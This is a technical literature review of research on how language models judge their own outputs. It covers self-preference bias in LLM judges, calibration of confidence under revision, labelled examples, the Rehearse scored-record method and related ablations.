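Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for question difficulty in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. They took cases where the judge's own answer was the worse of the two and measured the probability that the judge voted for it anyway. Then they replaced that answer with one from another model that had also failed the question, and measured the probability of a vote for the replacement. Because the question is equally hard in both cases, they counted only the amount by which the first probability exceeded the second as self-preference.

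The control explained 89.6% of the apparent self-preference on average, across 16 models and 37,448 comparisons. About half of the individual results remained statistically significant. The average covers very different cases:

| Judge and task | Vote for own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, general instructions | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B, mathematics | 30.6% | −5.1 points |
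| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54.1% | 20.0 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

The smallest Qwen model voted for worse answers about half the time, whether they were its own or another model's, so it was guessing. Some large models still clearly preferred their own work. On MMLU, the excess grew steadily with size in the Qwen2.5 family, from 2.8 points at 3B to 19.3 at 72B, the opposite of the trend Chen and colleagues found. Some judges favoured other models' answers, so the small average remainder hides strong self-preference in particular models.

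The two answers are imperfectly matched, because another model's failed answer may be better or worse than the judge's. On open-ended tasks, other models also determined which answers had failed. But Roytburg and colleagues got consistent results when they used only answers with the same mistake as the judge's.

Another way to separate bias from quality is to give the judge two equally good answers. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 20 models. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), more capable models were no less biased, and in some cases were more biased. Given this and the controlled results for Qwen, it is unwise to rely on a stronger model to judge its own work more fairly. Having the judge score several aspects of each answer separately cut the bias by 31.5% on average.

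Style accounts for part of the preference. When Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in the same lively style, Llama-3.1-8B's self-preference fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. Good and bad examples should therefore match in style as well as in length and topic.

The dispute over the size of self-preference matters less for self-evaluation than it might seem. A judge that approves its own wrong answer because the question is too hard has still overrated its work, even if it would have approved another model's wrong answer just as readily. Roytburg and colleagues' control shows that authorship causes little of the average error, which suggests that hiding the author will often leave most of that error in place.

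### Self-preference when the grader has an answer key

A grader with the reference answer has less room for favouritism, but two studies differ on whether any remains. In *Composition, Not Conversation*, Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 open-weight models on questions about images. Each model then graded the answers of all 11, including its own, against a reference answer, which produced an 11-by-11 matrix of average scores.

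A high score in the matrix can mean that the answers were good or that the grader was generous. To remove both effects, the researchers subtracted the answering model's average across all graders and the grader's average across all models, then added back the overall average:

$$r_{ij} = x_{ij} - \bar{x}_{i\cdot} - \bar{x}_{\cdot j} + \bar{x}$$

Here x is the average score that grader j gave to model i. The remainder r is positive when the grader scores the model higher than the grader's general leniency and the model's general ability would predict.

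All 11 models favoured their own answers, by 2.6 points on average. The weakest model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, did so by 12.9 points and the least biased by 0.5. Without the weakest model, the average was about 1.6 points. Overall leniency varied far more, with the most lenient grader's scores averaging 32 points higher than the strictest's. The method also does not separate favouritism from making the same mistake twice. A weak model that misread an image when answering might misread it again when grading and accept its own wrong answer.

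*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) found no such preference. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. They then graded all the answers with a rubric that included the official answer where one existed. On average, Luna gave its own answers 87.4% of full marks and Sonnet's 88.6%, while Sonnet gave Luna's answers 86.1% and its own 86.4%. Using the same subtraction as in the 11-by-11 matrix, each model was about 0.2 percentage points harsher on its own answers than expected.

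This is weak evidence that rubrics remove self-preference in general, because the study covered only two model families and used no human markers. Its models were also much stronger than the ones that graded the image questions, which may explain why the two studies differ.

Lin also tested which parts of the rubric mattered, using 12 of the questions. Removing the detailed criteria but keeping the official answer did not measurably change how well the graders agreed. Removing the official answer as well lowered a measure of agreement from 0.888 to 0.628 and raised scores by 7.4 points. Exemplars from other questions cannot supply the official answer to a new one, so they are a weaker aid than an answer key. They are better suited to work that has no key, such as essays and designs, but Lin's essay results show that such work is hard to grade. Even with a 26-level rubric, the graders put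 the six sets of essays within 4 points of one another, and without human marks there is no way to know whether the essays were that similar.

### Confidence under repeated revision

When a model revises its work several times, it judges its own text again in each round. *Beyond Accuracy* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied how this affects calibration in two small models, Llama-2-7B-chat and a Llama model trained to reason at length like DeepSeek-R1. Each model answered MMLU questions, wrote feedback on its answers and revised them over several rounds. The researchers measured confidence by the probabilities the models assigned to their answers.

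ECE tended to rise from round to round, and the models became overconfident. With simple prompts, Llama-2 also became less accurate, which widened the gap between its confidence and its accuracy. The reasoning model's accuracy dipped at first and then improved, but its ECE stayed high, so a model can improve its answers through revision without getting better at judging them. Reasoning step by step before answering generally kept ECE lower, especially for Llama-2. Both models are old and small by current standards, so the size of the effect may differ in newer ones.

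Huang and colleagues also tried to correct the model's confidence with temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a learned number before converting them into probabilities. They applied it before the revisions, after them or in every round. The paper is inconsistent about which worked best. In the abstract they favour correction in every round, but in the introduction they report the lowest ECE for a single correction at the end. Temperature scaling changes only the confidence, so it can't restore a right answer that the model has revised into a wrong one.

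## Labelled examples before a true-or-false self-judgement

Labelled examples in the prompt leave the model to correct its own confidence, whereas temperature scaling corrects it from outside. In an early test, Kadavath and colleagues had language models judge their own answers as true or false after reading other answers already marked true or false. The examples improved calibration more than discrimination. Tests of related methods on newer models have had mixed results.

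### The P(True) prompts

The models had between 800 million and 52 billion parameters. Each one answered questions from several benchmarks, including TriviaQA, arithmetic problems, GSM8K, Lambada (guessing a missing word in a story) and HumanEval (writing short Python programs). The researchers then put the answer into a new prompt that asked whether it was true. In outline, and with an invented question, one labelled example looked like this:

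> Question: What is the capital of Australia?
> Ideas: Sydney; Canberra; Sydney; Melbourne; Canberra
> Possible answer: Sydney
> Is this answer (A) true or (B) false? (B)

The final "(B)" is the label. The new question and the model's answer followed the examples in the same layout, with the label left blank. P(True) was the probability the model gave to "(A)" in that position.

The "ideas" are comparison samples. The model answered the question five times, with some randomness, and the prompt listed all five answers before asking about one of them. A model tends to repeat itself when it knows the answer, so the list carries information that a single answer lacks. The main comparison covered three prompts:

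| Prompt | Labelled examples | Model's own answers shown |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Six, the same for every task | The one it judges |
| With comparison samples | Six, the same for every task | Five |
| With comparison samples and task examples | 20 from the task itself | Five |

Kadavath and colleagues call the prompts with fixed examples zero-shot, which normally means without examples. But their appendix shows that these prompts contained six handwritten judgements, three true and three false, on general knowledge, sums and missing words. The experiment therefore compares six generic examples with 20 relevant ones, and provides little evidence about prompts with no examples.

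The researchers chose the 20 examples at random from the benchmark and do not mention balancing true and false labels. If the example answers came from the model itself, the mix of labels would have reflected its success rate, so a small model that failed almost every programming problem would have seen almost all "false" labels.

### Better calibration but little change in discrimination

With the fixed examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically lay near 50%, though the largest model still gave its right answers noticeably higher probabilities than its wrong ones. Using 20 examples from the task made the probabilities reasonably well calibrated. AUROC, which measures how well the probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones, improved less.

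We would expect this if the model used the examples to estimate how often its answers fail. Half the fixed examples were false, which suggests a failure rate of 50%, while a random sample from the task suggests a rate closer to the real one. But Kadavath and colleagues did not vary the share of true labels or shuffle them, so they did not test this explanation. The task examples also differed from the fixed ones in number and subject.

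The prompt with 20 examples and comparison samples had the best Brier score on every task. The Brier comparison did not include a prompt with 20 examples and no comparison samples, so it does not show how much the examples help when a model sees only the answer it is judging. That situation is more common, because generating four extra answers to every question takes a lot of extra compute.

Comparison samples clearly helped on short answers but helped less on code and worked mathematics. On those two tasks, the fixed prompt even seemed to do better than the 20 examples by another measure, the accuracy of answers that the model gave a P(True) above 50%. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that the answers' length may be responsible. Two correct programs can differ throughout, so five sample programs are harder to use than five sample names.

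Brier scores on these tasks can also be misleading. If a model gets 2% of programming problems right and always reports a P(True) of zero, its Brier score is an excellent 0.02, even though it cannot identify a single correct program. The smaller models got low Brier scores on code for much the same reason.

Models had difficulty judging their own answers. Models of every size distinguished right answers from wrong ones more easily when a smaller model had written them. Kumaran and colleagues similarly found later that models have unusual difficulty rejecting their own mistakes.

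Examples also failed to remove a bias in a separate multiple-choice test. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", even the largest model chose it too rarely, and putting 20 solved questions in the prompt did not improve its performance.

### From base models to chat models

Overall, the examples brought the probabilities closer to the actual success rates, but this is weak evidence that examples reduce overrating, because the models were not clearly overrating their work to begin with. A P(True) near 50% is too high for a model that is right 30% of the time and too low for one that is right 70% of the time. Arithmetic came closest to showing overrating, since almost every answer, right or wrong, received more than 50%.

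The models were also mostly base models, which lack the post-training that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found to worsen calibration, and they had no chat turns to mark an answer as their own. Kadavath and colleagues warn that some of their methods may work less well on models trained with human feedback. They briefly tested such models on ordinary benchmark questions and found that a single temperature of 2.5 largely repaired the calibration, but they did not repeat the P(True) experiment on them.

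Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested P(True) on six chat models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, using five sets of questions. The prompt contained up to 20 randomly chosen examples labelled true or false, and several of the model's own answers to the new question. P(True) had an average AUROC of 0.698.

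A method without labels did better. Semantic entropy sorts a model's sampled answers into groups with the same meaning and measures how widely they are spread:

$$\text{SE} = -\sum_{c} p_c \log p_c$$

Here p is the probability of each group c. The measure is zero if every answer means the same thing and rises as the answers diverge. Its average AUROC was 0.790. The P(True) prompt listed answers sampled in the same way, so the chat models had much the same evidence but used it less well, even with labelled examples. P(True) seemed to improve with model size. The study had no P(True) condition without examples and did not measure calibration, so the effect of the examples on these models is unknown.

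Newer models judge their own answers much better even without labelled examples. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two chat models to state the probability that their own trivia answers were true, and gave them no such examples. Claude Sonnet 5 had an AUROC of 0.959 and an ECE of 0.075. DeepSeek Flash had an AUROC of 0.920 and an ECE of 0.133, but it was underconfident. Its average probability was 77.6%, while 90.9% of its answers were right, so examples that made it stricter would have made its calibration worse. These figures come from 99 questions, and each model got only eight or nine wrong.

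In the same study, automatic marking rejected 14 of DeepSeek's 100 original answers, but Meyer and colleagues checked them by hand and found that four were correct and one question was disputed. A developer who used the automatic marks to collect bad examples would have mislabelled at least four of the 14, and each mistake would have taught the model to reject a correct answer. Asking for the same judgement in different words also changed the stated probability by 4 to 8 points on average, so a trial of labelled examples should keep that wording fixed.

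### Three examples before a stated confidence

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, tested examples with verbalized confidence. They asked three post-trained models how likely they were to answer a question correctly, before the models had answered it. The models had no work of their own to inspect, so this tested self-knowledge more than self-evaluation. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to make a similar prediction in a separate experiment.

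Yang and colleagues compared the stated confidence with expected accuracy, the share of 100 sampled answers that were correct. Their version of the Brier score is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(s_i-\mu_i)^2$$

where s is the stated confidence and μ the expected accuracy. If a model answers a question correctly 60 times out of 100 and states 60%, it scores a perfect zero. On the usual Brier score, which uses one answer at a time, it would average 0.24 on the same question, because each answer is either right or wrong. The two kinds of score are therefore not comparable.

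Adding three examples made the score slightly worse for every model on TriviaQA and slightly better for every model on GSM8K:

| Model | TriviaQA, no examples | TriviaQA, three examples | GSM8K, no examples | GSM8K, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.2717 | 0.2802 | 0.0444 | 0.0423 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.2459 | 0.2724 | 0.0455 | 0.0429 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.1204 | 0.1217 | 0.0247 | 0.0237 |

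Most of the changes are small, and the largest is a worse score for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA. With the examples, Olmo did worse on TriviaQA than picking confidence at random, which would score 0.2745.

Yang and colleagues say that the examples came from each benchmark's training set, but not whether any showed a question the model gets wrong. The models solved about 93% to 96% of the GSM8K problems, so three random examples would usually all be successes, and high confidence would be appropriate. On TriviaQA the models were right between 49% and 65% of the time, and three examples are too few to convey such a rate. The experiment is therefore evidence that a few examples won't always help, but it doesn't test contrastive exemplars.

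Labelled data helped much more when the researchers used it outside the prompt. They applied isotonic regression to several thousand labelled training questions, fitting a curve that converts each level of stated confidence into the success rate observed at that level. On TriviaQA, this cut Qwen3-8B's score from 0.2459 to 0.1661 and Olmo's from 0.2717 to 0.1840. The rank correlation between confidence and expected accuracy hardly changed (from 0.320 to 0.319 for Qwen3-8B), so the gain came from calibration. The comparison is uneven because three examples in the prompt hold far less information than thousands, but a developer who already has a large labelled set has good reason to try the curve first.

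### Solved tasks as examples

Most few-shot prompts contain solved tasks, such as questions with their correct answers, and no judgements of anyone's work. These can change a model's confidence too. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning*, gave the LLaMA base models between zero and eight solved examples and measured the probability that they assigned to their chosen answer. With the first few examples, accuracy and calibration error often rose together. The results for LLaMA-30B include:

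| Task | No examples: accuracy, ECE | One example: accuracy, ECE | Eight examples: accuracy, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (tone of film reviews) | 60.7%, 0.083 | 93.0%, 0.163 | 96.4%, 0.080 |
| CB (inference from short texts) | 50.0%, 0.069 | 69.6%, 0.312 | 79.6%, 0.181 |
| Commonsense QA | 35.6%, 0.048 | 58.9%, 0.232 | 65.3%, 0.289 |
| AG News (topics of news stories) | 37.0%, 0.261 | 83.0%, 0.043 | 85.5%, 0.047 |

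The first example raised ECE on six of the eight tasks. With eight examples, ECE was still higher than with none on four of the seven tasks with reported figures.

Some of this error is underconfidence. On SST-2 with one example, the model was right 93% of the time. Confidence cannot exceed 100%, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.07 of the 0.163 error, and the rest must be underconfidence. On CB, overconfidence could account for nearly all of the error.

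Zhang and colleagues also found that varied examples work better than a single repeated one. With eight different examples, LLaMA-7B reached 95.4% accuracy on SST-2 and an ECE of 0.064. With one example repeated, accuracy was 82.0% and ECE was 0.111. Eight near-copies of the same fault would probably make poor exemplars for the same reason.

Research on newer, post-trained models also finds that solved examples don't reliably improve calibration. *FewMMBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, reports no consistent improvement in calibration or performance. On average, the examples lowered the probability that models gave to their correct predictions.

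In *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026) tested four instruction-tuned models on classification tasks such as detecting toxic comments and answering medical questions. More examples generally raised accuracy, but expected calibration error (ECE) fell only slightly on average and sometimes rose. Choosing examples similar to the new question helped somewhat.

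The researchers then used the same examples to correct the model's confidence with a separate small network, Calibformer. As the model reads the prompt, it predicts each example's label from the examples before it, and these predictions can be compared with the true labels. Calibformer uses the model's confidence in each prediction, and whether the prediction was right, to estimate the chance that the model's next answer is right. Dhar and colleagues had trained Calibformer on other models and tasks.

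| Model | ECE, random examples | ECE, similar examples | ECE, random examples with Calibformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 0.257 | 0.183 | 0.072 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.209 | 0.180 | 0.055 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.122 | 0.102 | 0.045 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.102 | 0.083 | 0.049 |

A version of Calibformer that received only the model's confidence and whether each prediction was right did almost as well as the full version. So the prompts contained enough information to correct much of the miscalibration, but the models had not used it. One possible reason is that the prompt shows the correct labels but never states what the model predicted or how confident it was. Dhar and colleagues did not test whether adding those predictions and confidence levels to the prompt would let the model make the correction itself.

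## A scored record of the model's past answers in the prompt

A prompt can also show a model how its earlier confidence compared with its results. Fang and colleagues do this in Rehearse, a method they first posted in August 2025 and have since revised. The model plays 50 rounds of a quiz, states its confidence in each answer and scores points for being both right and realistic about its chances. The record then goes into the prompt before every new question. The researchers report a 58% cut in average expected calibration error (ECE), but most of that came from asking the models to reason step by step.

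### The confidence game

The quiz adapts a game for people, which Andreev, Alethia and Critch created in 2012 for the Center for Applied Rationality, an organisation that runs reasoning workshops. As Critch explains in *The Credence Calibration Game, by CFAR*, players choose between two answers and state a confidence between 50% and 99%. A player who says 80% gains 68 points if right and loses 132 if wrong.

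Rehearse extends the scoring to questions with k options. If the model states confidence c, its score is

$$S(c)=\begin{cases}\log_2(kc) & \text{if the answer is right}\\[4pt] \log_2\dfrac{k(1-c)}{k-1} & \text{if the answer is wrong}\end{cases}$$

A model that guesses at random and honestly reports a confidence of 1/k scores zero either way. To see why honesty pays in general, suppose the model's true chance of being right is p. Its expected score is

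$$E(c)=p\log_2(kc)+(1-p)\log_2\frac{k(1-c)}{k-1}$$

and the slope of this function is

$$\frac{dE}{dc}=\frac{1}{\ln 2}\left(\frac{p}{c}-\frac{1-p}{1-c}\right)=\frac{p-c}{c(1-c)\ln 2}$$

The slope is positive when c is below p and negative when c is above it, so the expected score peaks at c = p.

The researchers multiply scores by 30 for display. With four options and 90% confidence, a right answer earns 30 × log₂(3.6), or 55 points, and a wrong one loses 87. A model that is right 60% of the time would lose about 2 points per question by always reporting 90% confidence, but would gain about 12 by reporting 60%.

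The rule also rewards knowledge. Critch points out that a player who flips a coin and always says 50% is well calibrated but never scores any points. However, Rehearse does not train the model to raise its score. The scores are only text in the prompt, so they can affect the model only through how it processes them.

The 50 questions come from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, such as what happens if you swallow watermelon seeds. The researchers chose it because it tends to bring out overconfidence. Their sample record for the small open model LLaMA-3.1-8B begins with these three rounds:

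| Round | Model's answer | Confidence | Correct answer | Score | Accuracy so far | Average confidence so far | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 80% | A | −57 | 0% | 80% | Overconfident |
| 2 | A | 85% | A | +53 | 50% | 82.5% | Overconfident |
| 3 | A | 40% | A | +20 | 66.7% | 68.3% | Well calibrated |

Over all 50 rounds, the model was right 65% of the time and its average confidence was 83%. After the record, the prompt contains an instruction for the model to adjust if its confidence was too high or too low, followed by the new question and a request for step-by-step reasoning.

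### Separating the record from the reasoning

Fang and colleagues tested LLaMA-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-27B, gpt-oss-20B and OpenAI's o3-mini. They used 500 questions from each of three benchmarks: TriviaQA, GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. They repeated everything with five random seeds, which changed both the sample of test questions and the order of the game. They also ran the record and the reasoning separately, which makes it possible to take the headline figure apart. These are the averages over the 12 pairs of model and benchmark:

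| Prompt | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 63.5% | 0.311 | 0.318 | 0.641 |
| Record only | 62.6% | 0.279 | 0.288 | 0.658 |
| Reasoning only | 77.8% | 0.166 | 0.176 | 0.692 |
| Both | 77.4% | 0.130 | 0.166 | 0.677 |

The full method cut ECE by 58%, from 0.311 to 0.130. The record accounts for about a fifth of that improvement, since it lowered ECE by 0.032 on its own and by 0.036 when added to reasoning. ECE was 22% lower with the full method than with reasoning alone.

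Reasoning seems to have improved calibration mainly by making the answers better. It raised accuracy by 14.3 percentage points and lowered ECE by 14.5 points. When an overconfident model gets more answers right and keeps stating the same confidence, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy narrows without any change in how it judges its work.

This effect was largest on GSM8K, whose mathematics problems take several steps. When asked to reason, LLaMA went from solving 12.8% of them to 85.1%, and Gemma from 29.8% to 95.4%. These two model-dataset pairs account for 64% of the total fall in ECE from the plain prompt to the full method. Across the other ten pairs, ECE fell by 35%.

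The record still lowered confidence fairly reliably. On its own, it reduced ECE in 11 of the 12 pairs. The exception was gpt-oss-20B on GSM8K, which was already well calibrated and whose ECE rose from 0.011 to 0.049. But the reductions were often far too small. With the record and no reasoning, LLaMA solved only 11.8% of the GSM8K problems, yet its ECE of 0.770 implies that its average confidence was probably still close to 89%. Its record showed 65% accuracy on a different kind of question, which gave little indication that it would fail so often.

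### Opposite effects on discrimination

The record raised average AUROC by 0.017 without reasoning and lowered it by 0.015 with reasoning. If it had taught the models to recognise their errors, AUROC should have risen in both cases. These averages obscure a difference between the models. LLaMA and Gemma reason only when the prompt asks them to, whereas o3-mini and gpt-oss-20B reason before answering either way.

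| Prompt | LLaMA and Gemma: ECE | LLaMA and Gemma: AUROC | o3-mini and gpt-oss: ECE | o3-mini and gpt-oss: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| Record only | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| Reasoning only | 0.19 | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0.72 |
| Both | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.11 | 0.69 |

When the prompt did not ask for reasoning, adding the record raised AUROC on every benchmark for LLaMA and Gemma and lowered it on every benchmark for o3-mini and gpt-oss. Many of the individual changes are within the variation between seeds, but chance is unlikely to explain such a consistent pattern.

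LLaMA and Gemma started with AUROCs not far above chance, possibly because they gave nearly every answer the same high confidence. Seeing the varied confidence levels in the record may have led them to use more of the scale, so that their ratings reflected more of what they already knew. This would also explain why the benefit vanished once the two models reasoned. The researchers do not report how often confidences were tied, so this explanation is a guess.

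For the two reasoning models, o3-mini and gpt-oss, the record made confidence slightly less informative but brought its average closer to their actual accuracy. Zhan and colleagues found both effects when they showed a model the outcomes of earlier cancer patients. The results for o3-mini and gpt-oss are more relevant than those for the other models to developers using current models, nearly all of which can reason.

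Fang and colleagues' first version, which used no step-by-step reasoning, had similarly mixed results. On TriviaQA, the AUROC of the small Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.685 to about 0.62 while its ECE also fell. On MMLU-Pro, the AUROC of the much larger Qwen2.5-72B rose from 0.549 to about 0.61. Fang and colleagues argued in that version that AUROC hardly moves because the game rescales confidence without changing its order, but a pure rescaling would have left both AUROCs unchanged.

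### What in the record does the work

The record contains 50 of the model's own answers labelled right or wrong, so it resembles a set of contrastive exemplars. In the sample that the researchers print, however, each answer is only a letter. The sample shows, for example, that the model chose B when the correct answer was A, but it doesn't include the question or the options. The model therefore can't work out what its mistakes had in common, and the labelled failures give it little information beyond how often it fails.

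The rest of each entry gives the running accuracy and the average confidence, and usually ends by stating that the model is overconfident. A model could act on that statement without using the labels.

Two ablations, which are experiments that change one part of a method at a time, suggest that the details of the record matter little. In the first, the researchers varied the number of rounds for LLaMA and Gemma on two benchmarks:

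| ECE with the full method | 10 rounds | 25 rounds | 50 rounds | 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, MMLU-Pro | 0.324 | 0.353 | 0.329 | 0.382 |
| LLaMA, GSM8K | 0.077 | 0.084 | 0.106 | 0.104 |
| Gemma, MMLU-Pro | 0.252 | 0.255 | 0.264 | 0.290 |
| Gemma, GSM8K | 0.055 | 0.039 | 0.014 | 0.014 |

Ten rounds gave the lowest ECE in three of the four cases, although most of the differences are small compared with the variation between seeds. Ten rounds are enough to show that confidence is too high, but if the models were learning something detailed from the labels, 100 should have worked better.

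In the second ablation, the researchers replaced the logarithmic rule with a symmetric one, under which a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains. If both amounts equal s(c), the expected score is (2p − 1)s(c), so a player who is more likely right than wrong does best by claiming as much confidence as possible, and has no reason to be honest. Critch warns against this kind of rule because the best strategy is always to say 99%. Yet the symmetric rule worked almost as well, with an average ECE of 0.190 over four cases, against 0.178 for the logarithmic rule.

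In the first version, a symmetric game lowered ECE for Qwen2.5-72B on MMLU-Pro from 0.517 to 0.388, while a game with heavier penalties lowered it only to 0.410. The models were evidently not working out the strategy that would maximise their score. The symmetric game also included verdicts such as "You are currently overconfident", which encouraged lower confidence even though the scoring did not.

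These ablations don't settle the main question because none of them removes the verdicts, the running totals or the request to adjust. A prompt containing only "You were right 65% of the time, but your average confidence was 83%" might work just as well. The researchers also didn't shuffle the labels or give a model a false record, such as one showing underconfidence. If a false verdict changed confidence as much as a true one, the labelled answers would be contributing very little.

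### Caution without a record

A plain instruction to be cautious would have been another useful control. In *SteerConf*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested one on GPT-3.5 with an object-counting task. With an ordinary prompt, answers given at 100% confidence were right only about half the time. When the prompt also told the model to be very cautious and give most of its answers low confidence, such answers were right about 90% of the time. ECE fell by 16% and AUROC rose by 29%.

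So an instruction that contains no information about the model's performance can improve both measures. The gain in AUROC is less surprising given that GPT-3.5's ordinary confidence was almost useless on that test, with an AUROC of 0.503. Once the model said 100% less often, its confidence could begin to separate right answers from wrong ones. The model also answered the question again under the new instruction, so its answers may have changed along with its confidence. This was a single illustration on an old model, and newer models may respond differently.

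SteerConf itself goes further. It puts each question to the model five times, with instructions ranging from very cautious to very confident, and combines the replies as

$$c=\mu\cdot a\cdot\frac{1}{1+\sigma/\mu}$$

where μ is the average of the five confidences, σ is their standard deviation and a is the share of replies that give the most common answer. If the confidences average 70% with a standard deviation of 23 points and four of the five answers agree, the final confidence is about 42%. Over seven benchmarks, this lowered GPT-3.5's average ECE from 0.418 to 0.207 without any labelled answers.

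The formula can only lower the average confidence, because neither of the other factors can exceed 1. That helps an overconfident model but can harm one that needs less correction. On questions about business ethics, the method raised the ECE of LLaMA 3 from 0.150 to 0.265. A record of real results should in principle avoid this, since it can also reveal underconfidence.

A prompt can also tell the model to examine the work itself, which, unlike a general warning, gives it a chance to find evidence about that particular piece of work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), coding agents estimated whether a task had succeeded. When the prompt asked them to search for bugs first, ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for a GPT agent and from 0.37 to 0.24 for a Claude agent. AUROC stayed at about 0.55 for GPT but rose from 0.55 to 0.64 for Claude. The search raised the cost of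 each check from $0.23 to $0.52.

### Simpler uses of the same effort

Fang and colleagues compared Rehearse with a simple self-check, in which the model answers and then judges whether its answer is correct. The self-check lowered average ECE to 0.218 and gave an AUROC of 0.668, both better than the record alone, without any labelled questions. In the first version, which used different models, the game had been much stronger. For Qwen2.5-72B on MMLU-Pro, the self-check lowered ECE only from 0.517 to 0.504.

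The full method beat the self-check on average, but it also used step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning alone reached 0.166, better than any of the simpler methods in the comparison. There is even less reason to combine the record with reasoning for o3-mini, because the record alone produced a lower ECE than the full method on all three benchmarks.

The researchers left out statistical corrections such as temperature scaling and isotonic regression because these need labelled data. But the game also needs labelled data, and the right answers to its 50 questions could have been used for a simple correction instead. LLaMA's confidence in the sample game was 18 points too high. On MMLU-Pro, its ECE was 0.403 with reasoning alone and 0.329 with Rehearse. If it was overconfident at every level, subtracting 18 points from each stated confidence would have reduced the ECE from 0.403 to roughly 0.22.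 Subtraction would also have preserved the order of the answers, apart from any ties at zero, whereas adding the record lowered AUROC from 0.666 to 0.640. A correction based on TruthfulQA won't suit every benchmark, but the record has the same limitation.

Rehearse also uses three to four times as much computation as the plain prompt. The game only needs to run once, but the model has to process the 1,500-to-3,000-token record before every question.

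### Feedback on judgement and information about the task

Psychologists have found a similar split between calibration and discrimination in people. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, gave one group feedback on their performance at judging art history questions, such as whether they had been overconfident, and gave another group information about art history itself. The performance feedback reduced overconfidence without improving discrimination. The art history information improved discrimination but increased overconfidence.

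Rehearse's record mostly contains the first kind of feedback. It describes the model's judgement and gives almost no information about the subject, so it should improve calibration and have little effect on discrimination. The results for reasoning models are close to this, except that discrimination fell slightly.

The ablation on the number of rounds also has a human parallel. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had people make 200 probability judgements in each of 11 sessions, with detailed feedback after each one. Nearly all the improvement came after the first feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others, which is a reason to doubt that a record from one benchmark will correct confidence on every other benchmark.

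*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) found, in tests of six open models, that feedback can also weaken the link between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Each model read some word pairs and completed others. It later had to say whether it or the user had supplied the second word, and how confident it was. Without feedback, the models correctly identified 76% of the user's words but only 38% of their own. With corrective feedback after each answer, both figures were about 57%. The average of the two hardly changed, so the feedback had mainly made the models more likely to say that a word was their own.

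The feedback also slightly lowered confidence. In most models, though not in Llama 3.3 70B, it weakened the relation between confidence and correctness for words the user had supplied. Ranjan and colleagues could not calculate this relation for more than half of the runs, often because a model got everything right or everything wrong. Their task is also very different from judging an essay or a program. But the results show that telling a model when it is wrong does not always help it recognise its next mistake.

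Studying samples of the material worked better in an earlier experiment that Stone and Opel describe. Participants tried to tell European handwriting from American. Those who first studied samples of each were right 71% of the time, against 51% for those who had not, and their confidence better distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones. Their calibration improved too, but the original researchers attributed this to the higher accuracy, much as the gain from reasoning in Rehearse seems to come from better answers. For a language model, the equivalent would be a record that included the questions, the model's reasoning and an explanation of each mistake.

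## Coding contracts with earlier successes and failures in view

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) gave models a fuller record of their past work than Rehearse does. They offered each model a series of paid coding tasks and kept the earlier tasks, the model's code and the test results in the prompt. Several models became more cautious and earned more, but they improved little, if at all, at telling which tasks they could solve.

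### Estimates without feedback

The tasks came from BigCodeBench, a benchmark of 1,140 Python problems with automatic tests. In a preliminary experiment, Llama, GPT and Claude models read each problem and estimated their chance of solving it in one attempt, and they wrote the code separately. The prompt contained no examples but warned that wrongly predicting success would be a very costly mistake.

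Every model was still overconfident, though most were better than chance at telling problems they could solve from those they couldn't. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as general capability rose, and AUROC tended to improve. The Llama and GPT models showed no such trend, so a more capable model isn't necessarily a better judge of what it can do.

### Nine contracts in a row

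In the main experiment, the model acted as a software contractor and received nine offers, one after another. For each, it estimated its chance of success and accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code. It earned $1 if the code passed every test and lost $1 otherwise. It then saw the result and its total profit before the next offer.

The researchers built the offers from 271 problems that all the models had solved and 193 that all had failed. Nine contracts, each solvable or not, can form 2⁹ = 512 sequences. The researchers used each sequence once and filled it with randomly drawn problems. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after this work, so the researchers replaced any problem on which either model's result differed from the earlier models' result.

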